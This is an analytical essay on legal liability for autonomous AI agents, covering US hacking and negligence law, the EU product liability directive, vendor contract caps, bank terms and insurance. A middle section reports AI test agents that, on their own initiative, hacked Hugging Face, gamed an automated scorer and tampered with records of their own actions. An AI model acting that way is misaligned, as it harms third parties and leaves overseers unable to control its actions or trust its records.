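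The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), has this limitation. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), a defendant is liable only if they acted knowingly or, for some offences, intentionally. One offence covers people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they intentionally accessed the computer. A hacking victim can also sue for money under the CFAA, but must show a violation of the statute, which excludes claims for negligently designed software. A victim who can't prove intent therefore has only ordinary negligence and any other claims state law offers.

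A company cannot always protect itself by avoiding knowledge of what its agent does. Alston & Bird point to the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which someone who consciously avoids confirming a fact can be treated as knowing it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court required both a belief that the fact was highly probable and deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A company could meet that test if it stops reviewing its agent's actions because it suspects what the reviewers would find, but probably not if it stops because reviewing takes too long. According to Alston & Bird, no court had decided a case on criminal liability for autonomous hacking by AI agents as of the end of July 2026.

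### The attack on Hugging Face

The facts for such a case already existed. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own.

OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could solve hacking problems, some of which may have been impossible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts what later investigations found. About 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended. They spent most of their effort on getting the automated scoring system to accept those answers as legitimate, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly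 to learn how the scorer worked. They also tampered with records of their own actions.

No one at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and for a week no one there knew that they had. The main attack began on 8 July. *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice* (Rutherford, 2026) reports that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, after more than 17,600 automated attacks. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. OpenAI had an internal alert on 19 July, and the next day it found evidence that its agents were responsible.

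What people at OpenAI did matters more for negligence than what the agents did. They gave the models a very large budget to work on the problems and ran them without the kind of safeguards used in public products. Their monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI later acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

OpenAI disclosed a good deal, including a 37-page report on 26 August. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, but the activities leading up to the attack began in May. Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents. In a negligence case, Hugging Face's lawyers would want this missing material, because breach of duty depends on what the researchers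 asked for and what warnings they had before the attack.

A negligence claim would be strong on foreseeability. The agents' reason for attacking was bizarre, but unauthorised hacking is a foreseeable result of testing how well agents can hack, so Herbosch's argument about categories of harm still applies. Duty could be a problem, as it is for the clinic's payment, if Hugging Face's losses were mainly the cost of investigating and repairing its systems. The legal experts in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* also expected civil suits to depend mostly on negligence, and thought repeated incidents would make foreseeability easier to argue. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic soon disclosed that its models had also gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during similar tests.

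The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they* compares an agent to a dog. An owner who orders a dog to attack is guilty because the owner intended the attack, but OpenAI did not intend this one. Citing the law professor Gabriel Weil, the post also considers the rule that employers are liable for what their staff do. It argues that OpenAI would have been automatically liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal test. Courts have not generally treated software like an employee, but the analogy suits hacking well because it is obvious what the employee would have done wrong. Ritti (2026), in *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct*, raises possible intellectual property claims because the agents downloaded private code and data.

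A recent ruling on the CFAA helps developers, though perhaps not OpenAI. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which involved an AI-assisted browser that visited Amazon's site for its users, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) connects the decision with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The judges worried that a broader reading could make ordinary users criminals. But Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that the decision depended on its facts and left contract and tort claims open. OpenAI was running its own agents, so it could not attribute the access to an outside user, but a prosecutor would still need to prove intent.

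Hugging Face contacted law enforcement when it detected the intrusion, according to the legal news site Above the Law. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that after OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and asked for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and for the details of the attack to be published. Most victims don't have Hugging Face's public profile and can't make demands like these without going to court.

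### Whether existing law is enough

The White House maintains that existing liability law is a better way to keep AI safe than new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making creators liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety. David Sacks, the administration's former chief AI adviser, takes a similar view. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) contrasts their position with the doubts of legal experts who spoke to Bloomberg. One of them, Weil, warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

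Weil's claim is clearly right about crimes that require intent. It holds in fewer cases when applied to all liability, because a victim can still sue a careless developer or deployer for negligence. If neither was careless, there may be no one to sue, and then the administration's preferred deterrent is missing.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, gave a similar assessment at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue agents on 30 September. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm praised the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, as flexible enough for new situations. State tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices could support civil cases. But hacking and other criminal laws could fail because legislators wrote their intent requirements for human offenders.

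Ohm therefore suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent commits a cyberattack, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Ohm also recommended strict liability for serious physical injury or death connected with such an attack. Under that rule, an injured person would not have to prove carelessness, but it would not help the clinic's patient, because no cyberattack caused her illness.

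The administration has also put informal pressure on companies. The day before the hearing, AI executives signed a statement of safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI firms to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. This pressure may influence large companies that want to stay on good terms with the government, but it doesn't give victims a claim for compensation.

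### Proposed repairs

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican who chaired the hearing, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would amend the CFAA to create civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes the bill as introduced, but LaCasse writes of plans to introduce it. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, uses only the word "announced".

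*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a US Senate bill on liability for AI agents. An operator, roughly the deployer, would be liable if it knew that an agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

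OpenAI was both developer and operator in the July incident. On the facts it disclosed, proving what its staff knew about the coming attack would be difficult. The rule for developers fits much better. OpenAI knew its models could hack, since it was measuring how well they did so, and a court would only need to decide whether its safeguards were reasonable.

That rule is also the bill's most contentious part. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Criminal law seldom imprisons people for carelessness when nobody has died. Roll Call's account of Hawley's plans, from around the time of the announcement, instead says AI firms would be held responsible for reckless design. Recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so it would be much harder to prove. Both versions cover only hacking, and neither would help the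 clinic's patient.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is a broader proposal on civil liability. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026) emphasizes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue. Trahan released the draft in early October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

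The CLAIM Act would help the patient more than the other proposals, if it covers her kind of injury. She would still have to prove that the agent caused her illness, but she would no longer need an expert to say how a reasonable developer tests a prescription agent. Strict liability for defective products already reduces that need. The drawback is that a developer could have to pay for a clinic's decision to remove every human check. The developer might then charge such clinics more or require approvals in its contracts, but the draft seems to put less direct pressure on the clinic, which decides whether anyone reviews the agent's work.

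California has already made a more modest change to its law. Since 1 January 2026, under Assembly Bill 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The clinic therefore could not defend itself in a Californian court by arguing that the agent made the renewal on its own. But AB 316 does not make anyone liable who took reasonable care. The patient still has to prove negligence, and the clinic may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the developer was at fault. In effect, the statute bars the sort of argument that Air Canada unsuccessfully made about its chatbot, but does not resolve the difficult question of whether the defendant breached its duty of care.

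*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI firms but also override state AI laws. A federal duty could help a victim with purely financial losses, if it covered them and she could enforce it in court. AB 316 is a law about AI, but it works by changing the ordinary rules of civil lawsuits, so whether it would survive depends on the bill's final wording.

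None of these measures deals specifically with unauthorised payments. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which is before a Senate committee, comes closest. It would require consumers' shopping agents to follow their users' instructions and keep auditable records. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not specify whether the consumer, the seller, the platform or the agent's provider bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation.

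## Product liability for AI agents

Under product liability law, the clinic's patient can claim compensation from the agent's manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. She has to show that the agent was defective and that the defect made her ill. If she does, the manufacturer has to pay even if it tested the agent thoroughly.

Europe has had a product liability law since 1985, but its drafters had physical goods in mind, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces it and expressly lists software as a product.

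### Dates and countries

The new rules apply to products that first reach the EU market, or that a business first uses there, after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which would have left products released on that day under neither law, because the old law covers only products from before 9 December. The EU corrected the mistake in May 2026.

An agent that the clinic bought in 2025 stays under the old law, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, warns that a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules. Unless product safety law sets another threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and increases the danger. A security patch would probably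 not qualify, but replacing the agent's underlying model might.

The directive requires governments to write its rules into national law by 9 December 2026. At least five have done so. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Wolf Theiss's *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) adds Slovakia, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the German parliament passed its law in October. As of late November, Wolf Theiss's tracker showed only drafts in Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Poland and Romania. Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain in late summer.

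These delays matter because victims generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it into national law. Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively if parliament passes it late, but other countries may not do the same. For a while, a victim in Slovakia could receive more compensation than a victim with the same injury in Austria.

Suppose, then, that the clinic is in Germany and that both it and the agent are new to the market in January 2027.

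### Who made the agent

The German law covers software however the provider supplies it, so it applies whether the agent runs on the clinic's computers or the developer's. It exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside any commercial activity, but this exemption gives little protection to companies that build on such software. Wolf Theiss notes that under the Austrian draft, a manufacturer that puts free software into a commercial product can still be liable for its defects.

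Information, however, is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The developer of a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice might rely on this case. It would be a poor defence in a claim over the clinic's agent, because that agent issued a prescription rather than only providing information.

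The software company that sold the agent to the clinic is the agent's manufacturer. This would be true even if another firm had built the whole agent, because a company that puts its own name on a product counts as the manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this rule to businesses that sell AI agents under their own brand. The firm that trained the underlying model may also be liable, as the manufacturer of a component, if the model made the agent defective. If both companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either and leave them to settle their shares.

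If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If she can't identify any liable company there, she can ask the distributor to name one. The distributor becomes liable if it doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month. These rules make it easier to prove a claim when several companies contribute to one agent.

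The clinic would be a manufacturer if it had developed the agent for its own use, but merely using an agent does not make it one. It could also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying somebody else's agent outside the original manufacturer's control, and removing human approval might be such a modification. Suppose the developer designed the agent assuming that a doctor would approve every renewal, and the clinic's technicians wrote a script that clicks "approve" automatically. The script arguably changes what the product does and makes it more dangerous, so the clinic could be liable to the patient as if it had made the agent. But if the developer had supplied a setting that turns approvals off, it would have consented to the change, and the clinic could argue that the modification was within the manufacturer's control.

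### Defects in software that keeps changing

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers all the circumstances, including the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses and the other products likely to be connected to it. The clinic's agent renewed a prescription although the patient's file listed a medicine that made the renewal unsafe. People are surely entitled to expect a prescription agent to check for such medicines.

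Other errors will be harder to judge. An agent might make one dangerous mistake in 50,000 prescription renewals, where doctors make two. Its developer would argue that it is safer than the doctors it replaced, and a patient it injured would argue that a safe product does not poison anyone. The European Union did not set an acceptable error rate, and provided only that a product is not defective just because a better one exists. The patient probably has the stronger argument if an ordinary software check would have caught the mistake, and a weaker one if the drug interaction was obscure.

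Matthias's lift example raised the problem of behaviour that a machine's manufacturer could not have predicted. Under the directive, courts take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. The preamble says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. They lose that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a safety update within their control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, so the developer of an agent that runs on its own servers will rarely be able to argue that the product was outside its control.

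Manufacturers still have a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, including the time during which they kept control of the product. This could leave a liability gap. Developers will probably find the defence hard to use for ordinary mistakes such as misreading files, because experts already know that agents make them. It is more likely to cover a kind of failure that no researcher had ever seen. Countries may drop the defence under certain conditions. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

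### Losses that the directive leaves out

The directive compensates people for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Missing a meeting is none of these, so the executive whom Matthias's lift left waiting could not claim anything. A company cannot claim for its own losses, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the victim's claim.

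The directive covers the patient's illness. Her compensation includes the resulting financial losses, such as lost wages, and pain and suffering as far as national law allows. The directive also bars manufacturers from limiting or excluding this liability by contract, so the developer's agreement with the clinic cannot reduce what the developer owes her.

The directive does not cover the clinic's loss on the 5,000 boxes of gloves, both because the clinic is a company and because it lost only money. The payment to the wrong account is excluded for the same two reasons. If a personal AI agent emptied a consumer's bank account, the directive would not cover her loss either, because it would still be purely financial. ActuIA cites a warning from the bank JPMorgan Chase on 13 October 2026 that customers who give their login details to an agent will bear the resulting losses themselves. The directive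 also does not cover discrimination, so a rejected job applicant such as Derek Mobley could not use it against the maker of screening software.

The directive excludes property that its owner uses exclusively for professional purposes, and data used for professional purposes at all. Suppose an agent damages a laptop that a self-employed nurse uses both for work and to watch films at home. She can claim for the laptop and her holiday photographs, but not for her patient notes. If a clinic's agent wiped the clinic's records, there would be no claim for them either.

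Consumers can now recover small losses more easily. Under the old directive, victims of property damage bore the first €500 themselves. Wolf Theiss reports that the new laws in Hungary and Croatia abolish this deduction.

Many office tasks that agents perform, such as ordering, paying, invoicing and screening, can cause serious losses without injuring anyone or damaging anything. The new directive does not change the law for those losses.

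### Proving a defect from outside

The patient still has to prove the defect, her injury and the causal link between them. Because the developer knows how its agent works and she does not, the directive lets the court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible. This evidence could include the developer's tests of how well the agent detects dangerous combinations of medicines. The court may also require the developer to present the material in an understandable form, rather than just handing over a million lines of logs. Disclosure must be proportionate, and courts can protect trade secrets.

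Article 10 then adds several presumptions. A court presumes that the agent was defective if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to disclose, or if the patient shows either that an obvious malfunction caused the harm or that the agent did not comply with mandatory safety rules intended to prevent this kind of injury. Those rules may include duties under the EU AI Act. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if such defects typically cause injuries of that kind. Illness from a dangerous combination of medicines is the kind of injury one would expect from an agent that fails to check for such combinations.

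If the patient still faces excessive difficulties in proving a defect or a causal link after disclosure, especially because the technology is complex, she only has to show that it is likely, and the court then presumes it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. Countries may apply this rule differently, since the Finnish and Swedish proposals, according to Reed Smith, use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties".

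This is much better for her than a negligence claim, especially because the developer risks losing if it hides the tests it did. But a defendant only has to disclose evidence it has. If she sues the developer, the agent's settings and instructions may be held by the clinic, which is not a party to the case. A developer that never logged what its agent did has no log to disclose, and it is unclear how courts will treat a missing log.

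### A doctor who approved the renewal

Suppose a doctor at the clinic had approved the renewal after a quick glance. Under Article 13, a manufacturer is liable for all of the damage that a defect and a third party's act or omission cause together, so the doctor's part in the injury would not reduce what the developer owes the patient. The developer may be able to recover part of the money from the clinic afterwards under national law, without involving the patient. Only the patient's own fault, or that of someone she is responsible for, can reduce her compensation.

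The doctor could still matter earlier, when the court decides whether the agent was defective. Software that drafts renewals for a doctor to check does not have to be as reliable as software that issues them on its own. A developer therefore has an incentive to sell its agent as a drafting aid and to write in the manual that a doctor must read every prescription. The manual's protection depends on how customers can be expected to use the product. If the developer knows that doctors approve hundreds of renewals an hour, or offers a setting that skips approval, a court can judge the agent by that use.

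American law can give much more weight to a doctor's involvement. Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug usually has to warn only the doctor about its risks, not the patient. Courts reason that the doctor knows both the drug and the patient and decides whether to prescribe it. If the maker adequately warned the doctor, a patient who never heard about the risk has no claim against the maker for failing to warn her, though she may have one against the doctor. The rule covers only warnings, so it does not protect a company that sold contaminated pills.

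In some cases, a doctor's failure to read a drug's warnings protects the manufacturer from liability. In *Motus v. Pfizer*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2004, a widow argued that the maker of the antidepressant Zoloft should have warned of a risk of suicide. Her husband's doctor had not read the warnings that came with the drug. She lost because she could not show that a better warning would have changed the doctor's decision to prescribe it.

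A developer of prescribing software could ask an American court to extend the rule and treat the doctor who approves its agent's renewals as the intermediary. The developer would then have a reason to require a doctor's approval, no matter how little the doctor reads. A good reply is that, under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, a drug maker must warn patients directly if it has reason to know that their doctors will not be in a position to reduce the risk. Courts developed this exception for cases such as mass vaccinations, where no doctor considers patients individually. Much the same is true when a doctor has eight seconds for each renewal. At the clinic that removed approvals, there is no doctor to warn, so the rule should not protect the developer at all.

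Nominal oversight may therefore benefit a developer in the United States, at least in medicine. In the EU, its main benefit to the developer is as a reason to ask the clinic to pay part of the damages.

### The AI Liability Directive

The patient might prefer to sue the clinic, particularly if the agent was not defective and the clinic used it badly. Unless the clinic counts as a manufacturer, she would have to prove fault under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, to presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The claimant would still have had to establish the fault. The proposal would have narrowed the proof gap but left the liability gap unchanged where nobody had been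 careless.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) places the withdrawal within a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the decision in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026 and blamed national governments. He said that the Commission had supported the directive, but the governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He added that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already cover some of the same issues.

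Socialist and Green members used the same debate to call for new liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who helped lead the Parliament's recent revision of the AI Act, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook. But Axel Voss, a German conservative, also wants liability requirements, as part of an international inspection regime.

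The attack on Hugging Face explains much of the timing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, said in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that several members saw gaps in the law when companies run experiments that harm others. According to Stanciuc, even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

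The new directive already makes a manufacturer liable if its defective AI product injures someone at home, so Van Sparrentak's charger is not the best example of what is missing. The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because Hugging Face is a company and OpenAI was testing its agents rather than selling them. Van Sparrentak wants a new act to cover testing and development, which would fill a gap. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, argues in Soares's report for reviving the 2022 text, which would do something different. He says fines under the AI Act can punish a company without compensating its victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation when an AI system acts autonomously.

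### Whether AI is a product in America

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have long disagreed about where to draw the line between products and ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the contents of a book are not a product, but suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be one. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a man had allegedly committed a murder after he was released with the help of an algorithm that estimated the risk of releasing defendants before trial. A different appeals court refused to treat the algorithm as a product under New Jersey law.

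*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known ruling on generative AI. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on the company's app, Character.AI. She sued the company and Google, and in May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to verify users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. She also allowed the claim that Google was liable for supplying a component. It was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed it.

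Conway's distinction suits agents better than chatbots. An agent that renews a prescription without checking the patient's file has failed to do its job, and the renewal is not an expression of ideas. Even if the agent counts as a product, in many states the patient can prove a defective design only by showing that a reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm, which is close to proving negligence. An obvious alternative would be an agent that stops and asks a doctor whenever a patient's medicines have changed, so the absence of a human check could become the defect. American product liability, like the European kind, generally leaves purely financial losses, such as those from the gloves and the misdirected payment, to contract law.

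The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and allow liability claims when a system causes harm. In the announcement, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car that injures a child. The bill would remove the uncertainty that *Rodgers* and *Garcia* left about whether AI is a product. The proposed CLAIM Act would go further and make developers liable even if they took reasonable care. The AI LEAD Act went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. A year later, Hawley was still pressing for AI liability, a stance that Roll Call describes as at odds with much of the Republican Party and with the White House.

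## Who pays and what can be proved: contracts, insurance and records

Suppose the invoice that the clinic's agent paid into the wrong account was for €400,000, and the account holder has withdrawn the money and disappeared. The clinic still owes its supplier that amount. It will try to recover the loss from the software company that sold it the agent, the developer of the underlying model, its bank or its insurer. Even if one of them is legally responsible, it may pay little or nothing.

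### A €400,000 loss and a €24,000 cap

The clinic pays the software company €2,000 a month, and their contract caps the company's liability at the fees for the previous twelve months:

12 × €2,000 = €24,000

If the cap holds, the clinic recovers at most €24,000 from the company, even if it proves that the company was careless. The clinic bears the other €376,000, or 94% of the loss.

Most technology contracts have such a cap, which limits the vendor's liability to the fees the customer pays, according to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to contracts for AI agents. The clinic may not even get the €24,000, because vendors typically supply software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy and reliability. Many AI contracts also include a warning that customers should not rely on the system's outputs. That is reasonable for a draft email, but an agent's outputs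 include payments, and the agent is of little use to a clinic that can't rely on those.

Contracts also tend to exclude "indirect" or "consequential" losses. The software company might argue that the missing €400,000 is one of these. The clinic has a good reply, since sending money to the wrong place is about the most direct harm that invoice-payment software can do. The clinic would have more trouble claiming for lost profits or a damaged reputation, which Clifford Chance lists among the losses that agents are likely to cause and contracts usually exclude.

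Courts do not enforce every cap. German courts review standard terms even in contracts between businesses, and generally do not let a company use them to cap its liability for gross negligence. If the company breached an essential duty under the contract, the cap must be high enough to cover the typical, foreseeable damage. A clinic with a German-law contract might therefore recover far more than €24,000. A foreign vendor can try to avoid these rules by choosing another country's law, and American courts are usually more willing to enforce caps that businesses have accepted.

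The software company has accepted similar terms from the developer of its model. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* govern businesses that build on its models. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, these terms exclude liability for lost profits, revenue and data. With some exceptions, they also limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's user terms, which ConductAtlas also reproduces, set the limit at the previous 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater.

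In this example, the developer's liability cap may make no difference. The software company owes the clinic at most €24,000, so it can recover no more than that from the developer. The clinic has no contract with the developer, and negligence law seldom compensates purely financial losses. The software company's cap therefore leaves most of the loss with the clinic, as deployer, regardless of the developer's size or terms.

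Some contracts also specify whose agent it is. The *Terms of Service* of Molin AI, a software vendor, define an AI agent as one "created or configured by Customer", which makes it harder for a customer to argue later that the agent was the vendor's. OpenAI's *Service Terms* make anyone who builds a custom version of ChatGPT responsible for ensuring that the outside services it connects to comply with OpenAI's rules. The hosting company Vercel is less strict. Its notice to customers, *Updates to legal terms*, describes responsibility as "shared" when AI acts on their accounts, whether the AI is Vercel's own or a tool that the customer connected.

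The cap does not limit what the patient who took the unsafe prescription can claim. But if she wins €1 million from the clinic, the clinic will have difficulty passing on more than €24,000 of it to the software company. The clinic could try to negotiate an indemnity, a promise by the company to cover claims from outsiders. Clifford Chance find that the indemnities vendors offer are narrow and mostly concern intellectual property, not an agent's actions.

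Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, but buyers of off-the-shelf software usually cannot. Clifford Chance advises customers with weak contracts to limit what their agents may do and to require human review of actions with serious financial or legal consequences. This is sensible because, under the cap, the software company stands to lose only €24,000 and perhaps a customer, so it has limited reason to pay for safeguards against a €400,000 mistake. The clinic has much more reason to have someone check large payments.

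### Banks and their customers' agents

The clinic's bank will probably not pay either. Under EU payment law, a bank that sends money to the account number its customer supplied is not liable if the number was wrong, though it must make reasonable efforts to get the money back. Since October 2025, before sending a transfer, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the account and warn the customer if it doesn't. The warning helps only if someone stops when it appears. If the clinic's agent ignored it, the clinic would be in a worse position than if the bank had never warned it.

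American banks have addressed agents directly in their terms. JPMorgan's warning in October 2026 that customers would bear their agents' losses drew a lot of attention, but its contract already made this clear. JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), last updated on 18 March, has a section on outside AI agents. If a customer gives an agent her login, the bank will treat the agent's instructions "as if they were taken by you personally". She is responsible if the agent misinterprets her request, does something unintended or exceeds the authority she gave it.

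The customer must also monitor the agent. The bank does not promise to notice odd payments and does not have to investigate whether the agent had permission. If she withdraws her consent, she must keep proof that she did so in time and produce it on request. The bank's records of the instructions it received are binding unless they contain an obvious error. Either side can send most disputes about the digital services to individual arbitration, unless the customer opts out within 60 days of accepting the agreement.

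These terms define an agent as software that acts for someone in an "autonomous, semi-autonomous, or non-autonomous" way, so a customer who confirms every payment carries the same legal risk as one who confirms none. The terms also apply to business accounts, so an American clinic that banked with Chase and gave its agent the login would have agreed to them.

Other banks have followed, and the group now includes JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America (Hindustan Times, *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, 2026), as well as PNC and Citizens (Inteligencia, *AI Agent Liability*, 2026). Citi's terms reportedly hold the customer responsible even if criminals hack the agent and use the customer's login, but exempt Citi's own agents. Citi can test and control its own software, which is a fair reason to treat it differently, but the exemption also gives customers a strong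 reason to prefer Citi's product to a competitor's.

Federal law may override some of these clauses for consumers. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what a consumer loses through an unauthorised transfer, often to $50 if she reports a stolen card or login promptly, and she cannot sign this protection away. But a transfer does not count as unauthorised if she gave her login to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. JPMorgan's demand for proof of revoked consent closely matches this notice requirement.

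The exception refers to a "person", and it is unclear how it applies to software. Citi's clause on hacking looks the most vulnerable, because a customer who gave her login to an agent did not give it to a thief who stole it from the agent. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. The Act protects only consumers, so the clinic could not use it.

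In October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced that the bank was also blocking outside agents, according to *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026). The bank still allows customers to share data through approved intermediaries. The German bank Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August, but Hong reports that users had to approve each trade and that the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money. These limits greatly reduce the losses that could lead to disputes.

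### Insurance exclusions and cover for agents

An insurer could cover losses that the software company and the bank do not pay. For years, most business policies neither mentioned nor excluded AI, so a company could argue that they covered AI-related harm like any other harm. American insurers have begun to rule out that argument.

General liability insurance, which most US businesses buy, covers injuries to other people, damage to their property, and some other harms such as defamation. Many insurers use standard policy wording from Verisk, an insurance data company. In January 2026 Verisk introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to add to a policy. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and defamation "arising out of" generative AI, while a narrower version leaves injury and property damage covered.

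The wording defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. This definition covers the language models behind most agents. The exclusion makes no exception for outputs that a person approved, and American courts often read "arising out of" to require only a loose causal connection. An insurer whose policy contains the broad exclusion could therefore refuse a claim even if an employee had approved the agent's action.

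In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could include a spam filter. AIG told the newspaper that it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. The requests don't show whether customers' policies contain such exclusions.

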